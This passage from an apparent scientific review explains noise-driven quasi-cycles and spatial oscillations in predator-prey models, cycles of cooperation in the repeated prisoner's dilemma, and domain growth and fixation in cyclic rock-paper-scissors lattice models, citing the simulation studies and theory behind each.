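The statistician Maurice Bartlett had proposed similar equations almost fifty years earlier. According to McKane and Newman, he did not notice the resonance, so his cycles were too small to be of much biological interest.

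### How the swings depend on N

The linear equations also give the total size of the fluctuations, summed over all frequencies. For the example, the standard deviation is 0.84√N prey and 1.09√N predators. Since the mean numbers grow in proportion to N, the relative fluctuations shrink as 1/√N:

| N | Mean number of prey | Standard deviation | Mean number of predators | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
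| 3,200 | 320 | 48 (15%) | 1,309 | 61 (4.7%) |
| 32,000 | 3,200 | 151 (4.7%) | 13,091 | 194 (1.5%) |
| 320,000 | 32,000 | 477 (1.5%) | 130,909 | 615 (0.5%) |

If the number of prey varied like a count of independent random events, a mean of 320 would have a standard deviation of about 18. The actual standard deviation of 48 is 2.7 times as large. This ratio is smaller than the factor of 14 or 29 in the spectrum, which refers to squared amplitude and only to the frequency that responds most. The period does not depend on N, so a hundred times as many places give a cycle with the same period and a tenth of the relative amplitude.

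The theory assumes that fluctuations are small compared with the mean, so it fails in very small populations. With N = 100, it would give a mean of 10 prey with a standard deviation of 8, and numbers that vary so much would soon reach zero. McKane and Newman also warn that weak damping can put quite large populations at risk. For example, halving the death rate of predators in their model halves both the damping and the mean number of prey. At N = 3,200, the standard deviation of the prey then rises from 15% to 28% of the mean.

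### Limit cycles and synchronised births

Ecologists have long known that rate equations can produce a persistent cycle if a further biological mechanism is added. The usual one is satiation, which occurs because a predator needs time to handle each prey animal, so beyond some point extra prey no longer increase how much it eats. The Rosenzweig-MacArthur model includes this effect and has a limit cycle for some parameter values. McKane and Newman conclude that satiation may not be necessary to explain cycles in real populations, but their result doesn't rule out satiation in those populations.

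In a model with a limit cycle, as in the Brusselator, demographic noise makes the timing of the oscillations drift. Golmohammadi, Zarei and Grilli (2023), in *The effect of demographic stochasticity on predatory-prey oscillations*, measured this drift in 500 simulations of the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model with individual births and deaths. The variance of the populations' position on the cycle grew in proportion to time. It grew more slowly in larger populations, so increasing N makes this cycle more regular.

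In both models, an individual can reproduce at any moment, however recently it was born. Real organisms need time to mature, and related individuals may reproduce at nearly the same time. Giannakou and Waclaw (2023), in *Resonant noise amplification in a predator-prey model with quasi-discrete generations*, gave each cell a timer that sets its next division. In one version, division times followed an exponential distribution, as in the earlier models. In the other, they differed from the mean by at most 2%. The damping and all other parameters were the same in both versions.

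The nearly synchronous version resonated when the division time was close to the natural period of the predator-prey oscillation. With a carrying capacity K of one million, its swings then exceeded 10% of the mean population, compared with less than 1% for random division times. Their relative size stayed the same over a wide range of K at resonance, but fell as 1/√K, as usual, away from it.

Giannakou and Waclaw attribute the effect to noise concentrated near the division frequency rather than spread over all frequencies. But a limit cycle would be expected to produce swings that do not shrink in larger populations, so synchronised division may be sustaining an oscillation that no longer depends on demographic noise the way a quasi-cycle does.

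The effect requires quite regular division. It was clear when division times varied by up to 10% on either side of the mean, but barely noticeable at 20%. For the uniform distribution used in the model, these limits correspond to standard deviations of about 6% and 12%. Giannakou and Waclaw cite figures of 10% to 30% for the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, so ordinary bacterial populations may be too irregular to show the effect.

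### From a well-mixed population to a lattice

In the lattice model of Mobilia and colleagues, predation (rate λ) and prey births (rate σ) involve only neighbouring sites, and predators die at rate μ. Simulations can isolate the effect of space by applying the same rules to sites drawn from anywhere on the lattice, which makes the population well mixed again.

With λ = σ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the linear theory for the well-mixed version predicts that the standard deviation of prey numbers is 15% of the mean for 900 sites and 0.9% for 250,000. Simulated spectra agree with the theory at 900 sites, and at 250,000 the oscillation is hardly visible. When each site interacts only with its four nearest neighbours, the mean squared swing is still inversely proportional to the number of sites N. The main frequency is slightly lower than in the well-mixed version and almost independent of N. On small lattices,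 the swings are so large that a species easily dies out.

*Phase Transitions and Oscillations in a Lattice Prey-Predator Model*, by Antal and Droz, systematically studies the effect of size in a related model, on lattices of L × L cells with L between 100 and 1,000. Each cell represents a whole territory and is empty, contains prey, or contains both prey and predators. Prey spread to a neighbouring empty cell at a rate proportional to s₁, and predators spread to a neighbouring cell with prey at a rate proportional to s₂. A cell with predators becomes empty at rate 1, because the predators have eaten everything in it.

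The standard deviation of the overall densities was proportional to 1/L, and the oscillation frequency did not depend on L. Since the lattice has N = L² cells, the amplitude is again of order 1/√N. In a graph of total numbers, a lattice therefore looks much like one well-mixed population, but a map of the lattice looks very different.

### Pursuit fronts

In the simulations of Mobilia and colleagues, a random mixture of predators and prey soon develops rings. Prey advance into empty sites at the outer edge, and predators follow on the inside, leaving empty sites for the next wave of prey. The rings grow until they collide and merge. Predators and prey are rarely side by side, because prey that come too close get eaten, but they are 5 to 10 sites apart more often than they would be by chance.

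The fronts form even when animals never move, because offspring always appear on a neighbouring site, which is enough to spread both species. When Mobilia and colleagues also let animals hop to empty sites, at rates up to 1,000 times those of the other events, the patterns and the other main results remained qualitatively the same.

Antal and Droz describe how the fronts produce an oscillation in their model. Predators cannot spread into empty cells, so a group that has emptied its surroundings begins to shrink while prey recover elsewhere. When the growing prey reach the surviving predators, the predators invade the dense prey very quickly and leave another empty area behind. The same area therefore alternates between nearly full and nearly empty.

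### Why local oscillations disappear from the total

Regions that are far apart go through this sequence at different times. The distance over which they remain related is the correlation length, ξ. Antal and Droz approximate the lattice by M = (L/ξ)² regions, all oscillating with the same frequency ω and the same amplitude d, but each with its own phase φ. The overall share of cells with prey is then

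a(t) = a\* + (d/M) × Σ sin(ωt + φᵢ)

If the phases are random, most of the rises and falls cancel. The sum of M such sine waves has an amplitude of about √M, so the total oscillates with amplitude d/√M, or dξ/L. On a lattice with 400 independent regions, for example, the total swings about a twentieth as much as each region does. Averaging over separate runs hides the oscillations of McKane and Newman for the same reason.

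This explains why the same 1/√N law means something different on a lattice. A well-mixed population acts as a single oscillator, so its relative swings weaken everywhere as it grows, whereas a larger lattice contains more oscillators, each about as strong as before. Mobilia and colleagues confirmed this by tracking a small part of the lattice while they enlarged the rest. The overall oscillation shrank, but the local one stayed about the same.

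Early lattice studies had already found the same contrast. In *Stochastic Lattice Gas Model for a Predator-Prey System*, Javier Satulovsky and Tânia Tomé found only local oscillations in simulations, while mean-field calculations predicted that the whole population would oscillate together. Dobramysl, Mobilia and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic population dynamics in spatially extended predator-prey systems*, mention another early study, by Boccara, Roblin and Roger, in which the total densities settled down while local oscillations persisted.

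However, a local oscillation is weak evidence by itself. In the model of Antal and Droz, a single cell can only go from empty to prey, from prey to predators and back to empty, so it cycles for all parameter values at which both species survive. They therefore regard an area as oscillating only when neighbouring cells cycle together over some distance.

### When predators die out

On a lattice, predators need to be better hunters to survive than the rate equations suggest. The exact equation for their density a is

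da/dt = λc − μa

where c is the probability that a site holds a predator and a given neighbouring site holds prey. In a well-mixed population, c is simply the product of the two densities. On a lattice, a newborn predator takes the place of a prey animal next to its parent. Both then have one prey neighbour fewer, so c is smaller than the product when predators are rare and the surrounding sites are full of prey.

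Mobilia and colleagues placed one predator in the middle of a 512 × 512 lattice full of prey. From three million runs with σ = 4 and μ = 0.1, they found that predators can persist if λ is above 0.1688, whereas the threshold in the rate equations is 0.1.

Antal and Droz find a similar value. If prey refill empty cells immediately, the predators in their model spread like an infection in the contact process, a lattice model in which infected sites infect their neighbours and recover at rate 1. The infection survives if its rate of spread exceeds 1.65. When prey spread at a finite rate s₁, the fitted threshold for the predators' rate s₂ is about 1.65 + 1.28/s₁. Dividing the rates of Mobilia and colleagues by their death rate of 0.1 gives s₁ = 40, for which the formula gives a threshold of 1.68. This is close to the measured 1.69, although the models differ in their details.

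These thresholds also apply to infinite lattices. Finite size adds another cause of extinction, especially where the oscillations are strong. If s₂ is above about 5, predators on an infinite lattice survive however slowly the prey spread. But when the prey spread more slowly, fewer groups of predators last until the prey return, so the surviving groups are further apart and the correlation length grows. If the lattice is too small compared with this length, all the predators can die, and a single area of prey can then cover the whole lattice. Antal and Droz found that the smallest lattice on which predators survive is proportional to the correlation length. In this case a larger lattice protects the predators because some group is likely to be at a different stage of the cycle at any time.

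### Oscillations on a lattice are slower

In McKane and Newman's well-mixed example, the resonant frequency is 0.29, almost the same as the frequency of 0.30 at which solutions of the rate equations spiral towards their steady state. The difference is much larger on a lattice. In simulations on 128 × 128 sites, Mobilia and colleagues measured frequencies 2.5 to 3 times lower than the rate equations predict. *Population oscillations in spatial stochastic Lotka–Volterra models* (Täuber, 2012) reports frequencies 2 to 6 times lower for several models, depending on the rates.

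The model of Antal and Droz falls within this range. They found a frequency of about s₁/2 over much of the oscillating regime, whereas the rate equations give a frequency proportional to the square root of s₁ for slow prey. With s₁ = 0.2 and s₂ = 5, the measured relationship implies a frequency of 0.1 and a period of about 63 time units. Linearising the rate equations gives a frequency of 0.40 and a period of about 16, so the lattice oscillates about four times more slowly.

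Their account of trapped predators explains the delay. In a well-mixed population, predators benefit as soon as the prey start to recover, wherever that happens. On a lattice, they have to wait for prey to regrow across the empty ground around them, which takes a time proportional to 1/s₁.

Täuber derives the slowing more formally, starting from the random events. He calculates how fluctuations and correlations between neighbouring animals change the frequency, as a first correction for weak predation. The corrected frequency is much lower and varies with the birth and death rates much as it does in the simulations. In this calculation local interaction slows the cycle even without a finite lattice, which fits the finding that the frequency is independent of the lattice size N.

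Space and noise also remove the neutral cycles of the original Lotka-Volterra equations. Some of the simulations that Täuber summarises let any number of animals share a site, but the total numbers still show damped oscillations, and the same waves of prey and predators appear. Unlimited prey growth therefore does not preserve the classical cycle when predators must find prey locally.

### Can a whole infinite lattice oscillate?

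Local oscillations cancel only when distant regions are out of step. If the regions synchronised, the total would keep oscillating on a lattice of any size. Researchers have disagreed since the late 1990s about whether this happens, and the answer seems to depend on the number of dimensions and on how far animals can perceive each other.

In *Oscillatory behaviour in a lattice prey-predator system*, Lipowski simulated a model in which a site can hold both a predator and a prey animal. Each step of the simulation picks a site and updates the prey there with probability r, or the predator with probability 1 − r. Prey put one offspring on a neighbouring site that has no prey. A predator eats the prey on its site and reproduces, or dies if there is none.

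In one dimension, the total numbers fluctuated without a clear rhythm. In two dimensions, the spectrum was broad but had a peak for some values of r. In both cases, the standard deviation of the total fell as 1/√N, as it should if distant regions are independent. In three dimensions, with r = 0.3, the oscillations were very regular, and their amplitude appeared to approach a constant value as the lattice grew. At r = 0.5, the amplitude fell as 1/√N. Lipowski concluded that within a certain range of r, an infinite three-dimensional lattice would oscillate as a whole.

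The largest lattice in these simulations measured 150 sites on each side, or about 3.4 million sites. If the correlation length at r = 0.3 were also about 150 sites, the swings would seem to stop shrinking even if they vanished on much larger lattices. Mobilia and colleagues also simulated their model in three dimensions and found no persistent global oscillation, though most of the results they show are for two dimensions. The three-dimensional oscillation therefore occurs, at most, in some models and for some parameter values.

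In 2001 Rozenfeld and Albano reported a global oscillation in two dimensions as well. In their model, "smart" predators moved towards places with many prey, and "smart" prey moved away from places with many predators. They attributed the oscillation to a percolation transition, the point at which separate clusters join and span the lattice. If this mechanism were general, other two-dimensional models might have failed to show a global oscillation only because their animals interacted over too short a distance.

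Kowalik, Lipowski and Ferreira tested this possibility in *Oscillations and dynamics in a two-dimensional prey-predator system* by giving each site in Lipowski's model six or eight neighbours instead of four, on lattices of up to 1,000 × 1,000 sites. The oscillation of the total still vanished as the lattice grew. Sites in the three-dimensional model also have six neighbours, so the number of neighbours cannot explain why oscillations seemed to survive in three dimensions but not in two.

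However, the test does not refute Rozenfeld and Albano, because eight neighbours are still a short range and the animals did not seek or avoid each other. Mobilia and colleagues used a model somewhat closer to Rozenfeld and Albano's, in which predators moved towards prey, and again found only damped, irregular oscillations. They acknowledge that the difference may arise because their prey did not flee. Kowalik and colleagues limit their conclusion to models with local interaction.

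Theory also suggests a difference between two and three dimensions. Kowalik and colleagues cite an argument by Grinstein and others that oscillations of a whole system with local interaction can survive only in more than two dimensions. One can see why by picturing noisy oscillators, each of which pulls its neighbours into step while noise pushes it out of step. Small phase differences between neighbours accumulate without limit over long distances in one or two dimensions, but they can remain bounded in three, so distant regions can stay roughly synchronised. The argument allows a global oscillation in three dimensions but doesn't guarantee one, and it doesn't apply to animals that respond to each other over long distances.

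Approximate equations disagree about whether the oscillations last. *Stable oscillations of a predator-prey probabilistic cellular automaton* (Tomé and de Carvalho, 2007) compares two approximations for a two-dimensional model in which all sites change at the same time. The simpler one ignores correlations between sites and predicts only damped oscillations. The pair approximation, which tracks how often each combination of states occurs on neighbouring sites, predicts a limit cycle if predators live long enough. When prey and predators have equal birth probabilities, a predator's chance of dying must be below about 2% per step for the cycle to occur.

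The pair approximation describes a typical pair of neighbours and assumes that conditions are the same everywhere, so it cannot represent distant regions oscillating out of step. Its limit cycle therefore doesn't show that the whole lattice would oscillate. Kowalik and colleagues found a similar disagreement in their model. Improved mean-field equations predicted lasting oscillations for four or more neighbours, but simulations of the two-dimensional lattice did not show them. Antal and Droz's pair approximation gave no limit cycle, so even the approximate prediction depends on the model.

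In one dimension, predators and prey may not both survive. If a site can hold only one animal, the two species separate into blocks. Mobilia and colleagues found that, whatever the rates, the blocks of predators slowly merge and disappear until only prey remain. Predators and prey do coexist in Lipowski's one-dimensional model, where they can share a site and predators cannot block each other's way to the prey as easily.

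Most land animals live in an essentially two-dimensional world, and Lipowski notes that their recorded cycles look more like his irregular two-dimensional oscillations than the regular ones in three dimensions. He suggests checking whether populations whose members meet in three dimensions, such as fish, have more regular cycles.

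## Cooperation and defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The resonance that McKane and Newman found in a predator-prey model requires only rate equations that spiral into a steady state and a finite number of individuals whose births and deaths are random. Neither condition is specific to predators and prey, so strategies in a game should be able to cycle in the same way. Strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma do, although a finite population can also cycle there in a quite different way.

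In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5 and the cooperator earns S = 0.1. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, let each pair of players meet for ten rounds. Some players always cooperate and some always defect. Others play tit-for-tat: they cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. Keeping track of those moves has a cost c. With c = 0.8, the totals over ten rounds are:

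| | against a cooperator | against a defector | against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Defector earns | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat earns | 29.2 | 8.3 | 29.2 |

Defection is the only strict equilibrium, because only in a population of defectors does every player who switches alone earn less than before.

### Why each strategy gives way to the next

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 8.3 per meeting, while the defectors earn 10 from each other. But tit-for-tat players earn 29.2 from one another, so they do better than defectors once they make up about 10% of the population. In an infinite population, a smaller share would die out. In a population of 100, they can spread if chance raises their number to twelve. Longer meetings lower the 10% threshold, because tit-for-tat loses to a defector only in the first round but gains from mutual cooperation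 in every round. With 100 rounds per meeting, the threshold is below 1%.

Unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players because they receive the same cooperation without the payoff deduction for playing tit-for-tat. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives another reason. If players sometimes defect by mistake, two tit-for-tat players may retaliate against each other for a long time, whereas cooperators ignore the mistake.

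Once cooperators are common, defectors earn 50 from each of them and spread quickly. This completes the cycle, which differs slightly from rock-paper-scissors because tit-for-tat beats defection only above the threshold.

### Jumps between nearly uniform populations

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied the strategies always defect, tit-for-tat and always cooperate in a finite, well-mixed population with mutation. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to cooperation and back to defection. Averaged over time, it could consist almost entirely of tit-for-tat players, even though defection was the only strict equilibrium.

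Mutation keeps this cycle from ending in fixation. Each offspring adopts each of the two strategies its parent does not use with probability u, so a lost strategy can always return and no state is absorbing.

If mutation is very rare, the population nearly always consists of a single strategy. From time to time a mutant appears, and its descendants either die out or take over before the next mutant arrives. The cycle is then a series of jumps between three uniform states. How long each state lasts depends on how many mutants fail before one succeeds.

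The payoffs determine these odds because, in the Moran process, players reproduce in proportion to their payoff. Each offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. In a population of 100 with the payoffs above, a single tit-for-tat player has a 1.9% chance of taking over from defectors. A single cooperator has a 2.9% chance of taking over from tit-for-tat players, and a single defector has a 41% chance of taking over from cooperators. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would have a 1% chance. Takeovers in the opposite direction are much less likely.

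Cooperation therefore ends soon after it begins, while defection and tit-for-tat last longer. The same calculation gives the share of time that the population spends at tit-for-tat:

| Population size N | No cost | Cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 57% |
| 100 | 81% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 57% | less than 0.01% |

The population spends most of the remaining time in defection. Without a cost, cooperators can replace tit-for-tat players only by random drift, which succeeds with probability 1/N, so tit-for-tat withstands more mutants in a larger population. But a larger population also makes it harder for tit-for-tat to replace defection, because the threshold it must reach is a fixed percentage of the population and therefore a larger number of players. The first effect is stronger between 20 and 100 players, and the second between 100 and 1,000. A cost raises the threshold and gives cooperators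 at least a 2.7% chance of replacing tit-for-tat, however large the population.

The claim about the time average therefore depends on N, the cost and the number of rounds. Imhof and colleagues had stated a similar result without proof. In *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) proved a version that omits the cost and adds a fourth strategy, win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one.

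They find that for any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population spends nearly all its time in defection. But for any range of population sizes above a certain minimum, the population spends nearly all its time in tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift if there are enough rounds. With payoffs of 5 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, tit-for-tat alone takes up nearly all the time. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were slightly higher, tit-for-tat would take up two thirds of the time and win-stay lose-shift one third.

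These results assume that mutation is rare enough for each contest to end before the next begins. When a mutant with no advantage takes over a population of N players, it needs about N generations to do so. With a mutation rate of u, about 2uN² new mutants appear in that time, so for 100 players u must be far below one in 20,000.

### A mixed state that depends on mutation

In a population of 12,000 with u = 0.01, about 240 mutants appear in each generation, so all three strategies are nearly always present. The rate equations for this case add mutation to the replicator equation:

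dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ) + u(φ − 3xᵢfᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i, and φ is the average payoff in the whole population. The last term adds the offspring that mutate into strategy i and subtracts those that mutate out of it. For the Moran process, the right-hand side is divided by 2φ, which changes the speed but not the steady states.

With c = 0.8 and no mutation, the three strategies earn the same when the population is 37.6% cooperators, 9.9% defectors and 52.5% tit-for-tat players. Populations near this mixed state move away from it. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) analyse a version with infinitely many rounds, in which any positive cost leads to a population of defectors in the long run.

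Bladon and colleagues find that mutation can make the mixed state attracting. At c = 0.8, this happens when the mutation rate u rises above about 0.0016. A second attracting state, consisting almost entirely of defectors, persists until u reaches about 0.005. Between these two values, whether cooperation survives depends on the starting point. At higher mutation rates, only the mixed state is attracting.

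The population spirals into the mixed state when the mutation rate is just above the threshold of 0.0016, and still does at 0.01 and 0.05, the values that Bladon and colleagues use in their simulations. At the maximum rate of 1/3, where an offspring adopts each strategy with equal probability, the equations for the Moran process no longer produce oscillations.

Below the threshold, the population may settle on a limit cycle, which cannot occur in the three-strategy replicator equation without mutation. Imhof and colleagues had found such a cycle with mutation in all directions, and Toupo and colleagues show that mutation in a single direction is enough. Each of the six possible one-way mutations produces a limit cycle for some values of cost and mutation rate, and the cycle always runs in the same order. When only tit-for-tat players mutate, and only into cooperators, the limit cycle exists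 alongside an attracting state of pure defection, so not every population will cycle.

### Quasi-cycles around the mixed state

Where solutions of the rate equations spiral inwards, demographic noise sustains quasi-cycles. Bladon and colleagues analyse these with the method of McKane and Newman. For u = 0.01, c = 0.8 and 12,000 players, the predicted power spectra of all three strategies have a clear peak at an angular frequency of about 0.05, and spectra from roughly 10,000 simulated runs match them almost perfectly. The period is about 126 units of time, or 63 generations, because the number of births per unit of time is half the number of players.

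The steady state at this mutation rate contains about 32% cooperators, 14% defectors and 54% tit-for-tat players. Without noise, each swing would be about an eighth as large as the one before. The linear equations give a standard deviation of 3.1/√N for the share of defectors. With 12,000 players, this is 2.8 percentage points, almost nine times what it would be if each player chose a strategy independently with the steady-state probabilities. With 1,000 players, it would be about 10 points around a mean of 14%, which is too large for a theory that assumes small fluctuations.

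Bladon and colleagues point out that cooperators may outnumber both other strategies for part of the cycle. Someone who observes the population for much less than one period could then conclude that cooperation dominates. In their example with 12,000 players, cooperators are very unlikely to take the lead, since tit-for-tat is ahead of cooperation by 22 points in the steady state. For cooperators to lead, the population would have to be smaller or the mutation rate closer to the threshold of 0.0016, where the damping is weaker and the swings are larger.

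They also study a version with win-stay lose-shift and occasional mistakes. In this version, defectors and win-stay lose-shift players oscillate most strongly, and win-stay lose-shift players can at times be the largest group even if defectors are the largest in the steady state. The mechanism does not require a social dilemma, since *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) describes quasi-cycles in rock-paper-scissors at low mutation rates.

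### How the two cycles differ

Bladon and colleagues present their theory as an explanation of the cycles that Imhof and colleagues had simulated. The theory explains oscillations around a mixed state, but it cannot describe jumps between nearly uniform populations, because those fluctuations are as large as the population.

Both cycles run in the same order, but they respond differently to the population size N and the mutation rate u. As in the predator-prey model, the period of the quasi-cycle doesn't depend on N, and its relative swings shrink as 1/√N. The jumps always cover nearly the full range from none to all, at irregular intervals whose average length is inversely proportional to u. With 100 players and a cost of 0.8, a full round takes about 0.9/u generations on average, or 900,000 if u is one in a million.

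Even rare mutation restarts a process that would otherwise have ended in fixation. When mutation is frequent, it also makes the mixed state attracting, which gives the population a steady state to oscillate around.

### The effect of the update rule

The quasi-cycle also depends on how players change strategy. Bladon and colleagues compare the Moran process, its linearised version, local update and the Fermi rule, in which the probability of copying another player is an S-shaped function of the payoff difference. At c = 0.8 and u = 0.05, all four produce quasi-cycles. The two Moran processes have almost identical spectra, but the Fermi rule gives faster and larger oscillations.

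The swings are larger under the Fermi rule because the mixed state becomes unstable at a higher mutation rate than under the other rules. At u = 0.05 it is therefore closer to instability, and its oscillations are less damped.

The higher frequency probably comes from stronger selection. Local update divides payoff differences by the largest possible difference, which is about 21 here, while the Fermi rule uses them directly. If a role model earns 2 more than a player, the player copies it with a probability of 55% under local update and 88% under the Fermi rule. The comparison therefore changes both the form of the rule and the strength of selection, and a Fermi rule with weaker selection might behave more like the others.

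### The same strategies on a lattice

Tit-for-tat has an advantage on a lattice because its players can form clusters. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, give each player four neighbours. Two players who cooperate each earn 1, and a defector earns b, between 1 and 2, from a cooperator but nothing from a tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat players lose c per neighbour, but their first-round loss to defectors is left out. A tit-for-tat player with k neighbours who are cooperators or tit-for-tat players earns k − 4c. Two neighbouring tit-for-tat players surrounded by defectors each earn 1 − 4c, while the defectors earn nothing, so the pair can spread if c is below 1/4. In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat players would need a fixed share of the whole population to spread.

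On square lattices of 400 × 400 to 5,000 × 5,000 players, all three strategies coexist if the cost is low enough (below 0.468 for b = 1.99). Fronts between the strategies keep moving across the lattice, so the strategies still cycle locally, but their overall shares stay constant, as in two-dimensional predator-prey models.

Szolnoki and colleagues do not measure how the remaining fluctuations in the total depend on lattice size. If distant regions change independently, these fluctuations should be smaller on larger lattices, as in Antal and Droz's model.

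Interventions can have unexpected effects in such a loop. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a higher temptation b reduces the share of defectors and increases that of tit-for-tat players. Defectors benefit if an outside influence turns randomly chosen tit-for-tat players into unconditional cooperators. *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints* finds that, in two or more dimensions, a small amount of this enforced cooperation can reduce overall cooperation.

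The square lattice prevents global oscillations because it has no long-range links. When Szolnoki and colleagues instead connected each player to four others at random, the strategies' shares of the whole population could oscillate. With b = 1.6 and 25 million players, the shares oscillated at a cost of 0.01, were constant at 0.08, oscillated again from 0.125 to 0.17, and were constant again at 0.25. At higher costs, only defectors remained.

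Approximate equations for an infinite population also predict these global oscillations. The oscillations are not quasi-cycles, because quasi-cycles would be very small among 25 million players. For some values of b and c, each strategy in turn takes over almost the whole population.

During such a swing, the rarest strategy can disappear even from a very large population. Szolnoki and colleagues saw this happen with up to 25 million players. To prevent it, they changed the strategy of one player in 100,000 at random in each step. They report that these mutations did not shift the boundaries between constant and oscillating shares. But where the swings are that large, a finite population still needs mutation to keep cycling.

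## Rock-paper-scissors on fixed lattices and networks

The strategies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma cycle only locally on a square lattice, but they can oscillate across a whole random network. Payoffs, costs and mutation influence that result. Rock-paper-scissors among individuals that never move is a simpler test, because the outcome depends only on who neighbours whom and on the number of sites N.

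### The lattice model

Tainaka (1988), in *Lattice Model for the Lotka-Volterra System*, put the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model on a lattice. The simulation works as follows:

1. Place one individual on each of the N sites, with strategy A, B or C.
2. Pick a site at random, and then one of its neighbours.
3. If the two individuals have different strategies, replace the loser with a copy of the winner. As before, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
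4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. N repetitions count as one unit of time.

Tainaka joined opposite edges of the lattice so that no site lies on a border. In one dimension, this turns the row into a ring. If step 2 picked two individuals from anywhere on the lattice, the population would be well mixed and would follow the neutral cycles of the rate equations, apart from demographic noise.

### Why a ring ends with one strategy

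On a ring, neighbours with the same strategy form domains, and contests happen only at the walls between them. Every wall moves, because one of the two strategies beside it beats the other. If A beats B, a wall with A on its left and B on its right moves to the right.

A domain disappears when its two walls meet. Suppose five neighbouring domains have the strategies C, A, B, C and A. Each strategy beats the one to its right, so all four walls move to the right. But they move at random moments, so the wall behind B may catch up with the wall in front of it. B then disappears, which leaves an A domain between two C domains. Since C beats A, this A domain disappears too, and the two C domains merge, leaving two domains in place of the original five.

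New domains cannot form, because a strategy can enter a domain only from its ends and so never splits it. The number of domains therefore falls until a single strategy fills the ring.

Frachebourg, Krapivsky and Ben-Naim, in *Spatial organization in cyclic Lotka-Volterra systems*, worked out how fast the domains grow. Their argument is simplest when all sites update simultaneously. All walls then move at the same speed, so a wall can only meet one coming the other way, and both disappear. In a random stretch with n walls, one direction has a surplus of about √n, and only the surplus survives. After t steps, walls have cancelled in this way across stretches about t sites long, leaving about √t walls in each, so the average domain is about √t sites long.

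With Tainaka's random updating, walls that move in the same direction also meet. These meetings alone would leave about √t walls in a stretch of length t. The surplus of walls moving in one direction over the other is about the square root of that number, or t^(1/4), so the average domain size grows as t^(3/4). Meetings between walls moving in the same direction, or between walls moving in opposite directions, would each produce growth as √t alone, but together they produce faster growth.

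In 100 simulations with a million sites each, Frachebourg and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.79, which appeared to approach 3/4 at late times. Tainaka had found about 0.8 for equal starting shares and 1.2 for shares of 7:2:1. But Frachebourg and colleagues also found 3/4 for unequal shares, so Tainaka's value of 1.2 is probably due to much shorter simulations.

As the domains grow, the local cycles slow down. A site changes strategy only when a wall passes, and the average number of changes grows with time t as t^(1/4), so the number doubles when the elapsed time increases sixteenfold. Bramson and Griffeath (1989), in *Flux and Fixation in Cyclic Particle Systems*, proved that on an infinite line with three or four strategies, every site keeps changing forever. *Clustering in the three and four color cyclic particle systems* (2017) proves their conjecture that any two sites nevertheless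 become ever more likely to have the same strategy.

On a finite ring, the walls that move in the minority direction disappear after a time of order N. Tainaka saw the remaining domains line up in a repeating order and rotate around the ring as they gradually merged. Their walls meet only because they move at random moments. The distance between two walls changes by about √t in a time t, so the last mergers should take a time of order N². This is longer than the time of order N in a well-mixed population, but both are powers of N, so coexistence is neutral in both cases.

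If a ring starts with more walls moving in one direction than the other, its domains rotate forever under simultaneous updating, because there is no random timing to end the rotation. Every site then cycles regularly, while the overall share of each strategy stays constant.

### Frozen states with more strategies

In a loop of four strategies, A does not compete with C, and B does not compete with D. A wall between two such strategies stands still until a moving wall reaches it. Frachebourg and colleagues found that the domains grow more slowly, as t^(1/3). They also found that a finite ring eventually freezes with only A and C left, or only B and D, after a time proportional to N^(3/2).

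With five strategies, a ring can freeze while it still contains all of them. In the order A, C, E, B, D, for example, no domain competes with its neighbours, so nothing can change. Bramson and Griffeath proved that with five or more strategies every site on an infinite line eventually stops changing. Researchers also call this fixation, although several strategies survive. In an approximate calculation by Frachebourg and colleagues, the frozen domains for five strategies average 3.3 sites in length.

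A frozen state is absorbing, so its strategies coexist permanently even in a small population, but they no longer cycle. Permanent coexistence is therefore not evidence of an ongoing cycle.

In higher dimensions, freezing requires more strategies. A lattice is frozen once no two neighbours have strategies that are adjacent in the loop. In a random mixture, two thirds of neighbouring pairs can compete with three strategies, but only one seventh can with fourteen. With many strategies, the first contests may therefore eliminate the competing pairs before enough new ones form.

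Frachebourg and Krapivsky, in *Fixation in a cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, used a pair approximation to estimate the minimum number of strategies at which the system freezes. In d dimensions, the estimate is 4.56 × (2d − 1), where 2d − 1 is the number of neighbours a site has besides its current opponent. Rounded up, this gives 5, 14 and 23 strategies in one, two and three dimensions.

The evidence for these thresholds varies. The threshold of five agrees with Bramson and Griffeath's proof. For two dimensions, Frachebourg and Krapivsky simulated square lattices of up to 2,048 × 2,048 sites. With 14 strategies, the lattice always froze. With 13, lattices of at least 256 × 256 sites usually kept changing, while some smaller ones froze by chance. Since a larger lattice might keep changing with 14 strategies, the simulations show only that the threshold is at least 14. Frachebourg and Krapivsky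 report no simulations for the threshold of 23.

The update rule also matters. *Fixation in cyclically competing species on a directed graph with quenched disorder* (2014) cites a proof that two-dimensional lattices with deterministic updating never freeze, whatever the number of strategies.

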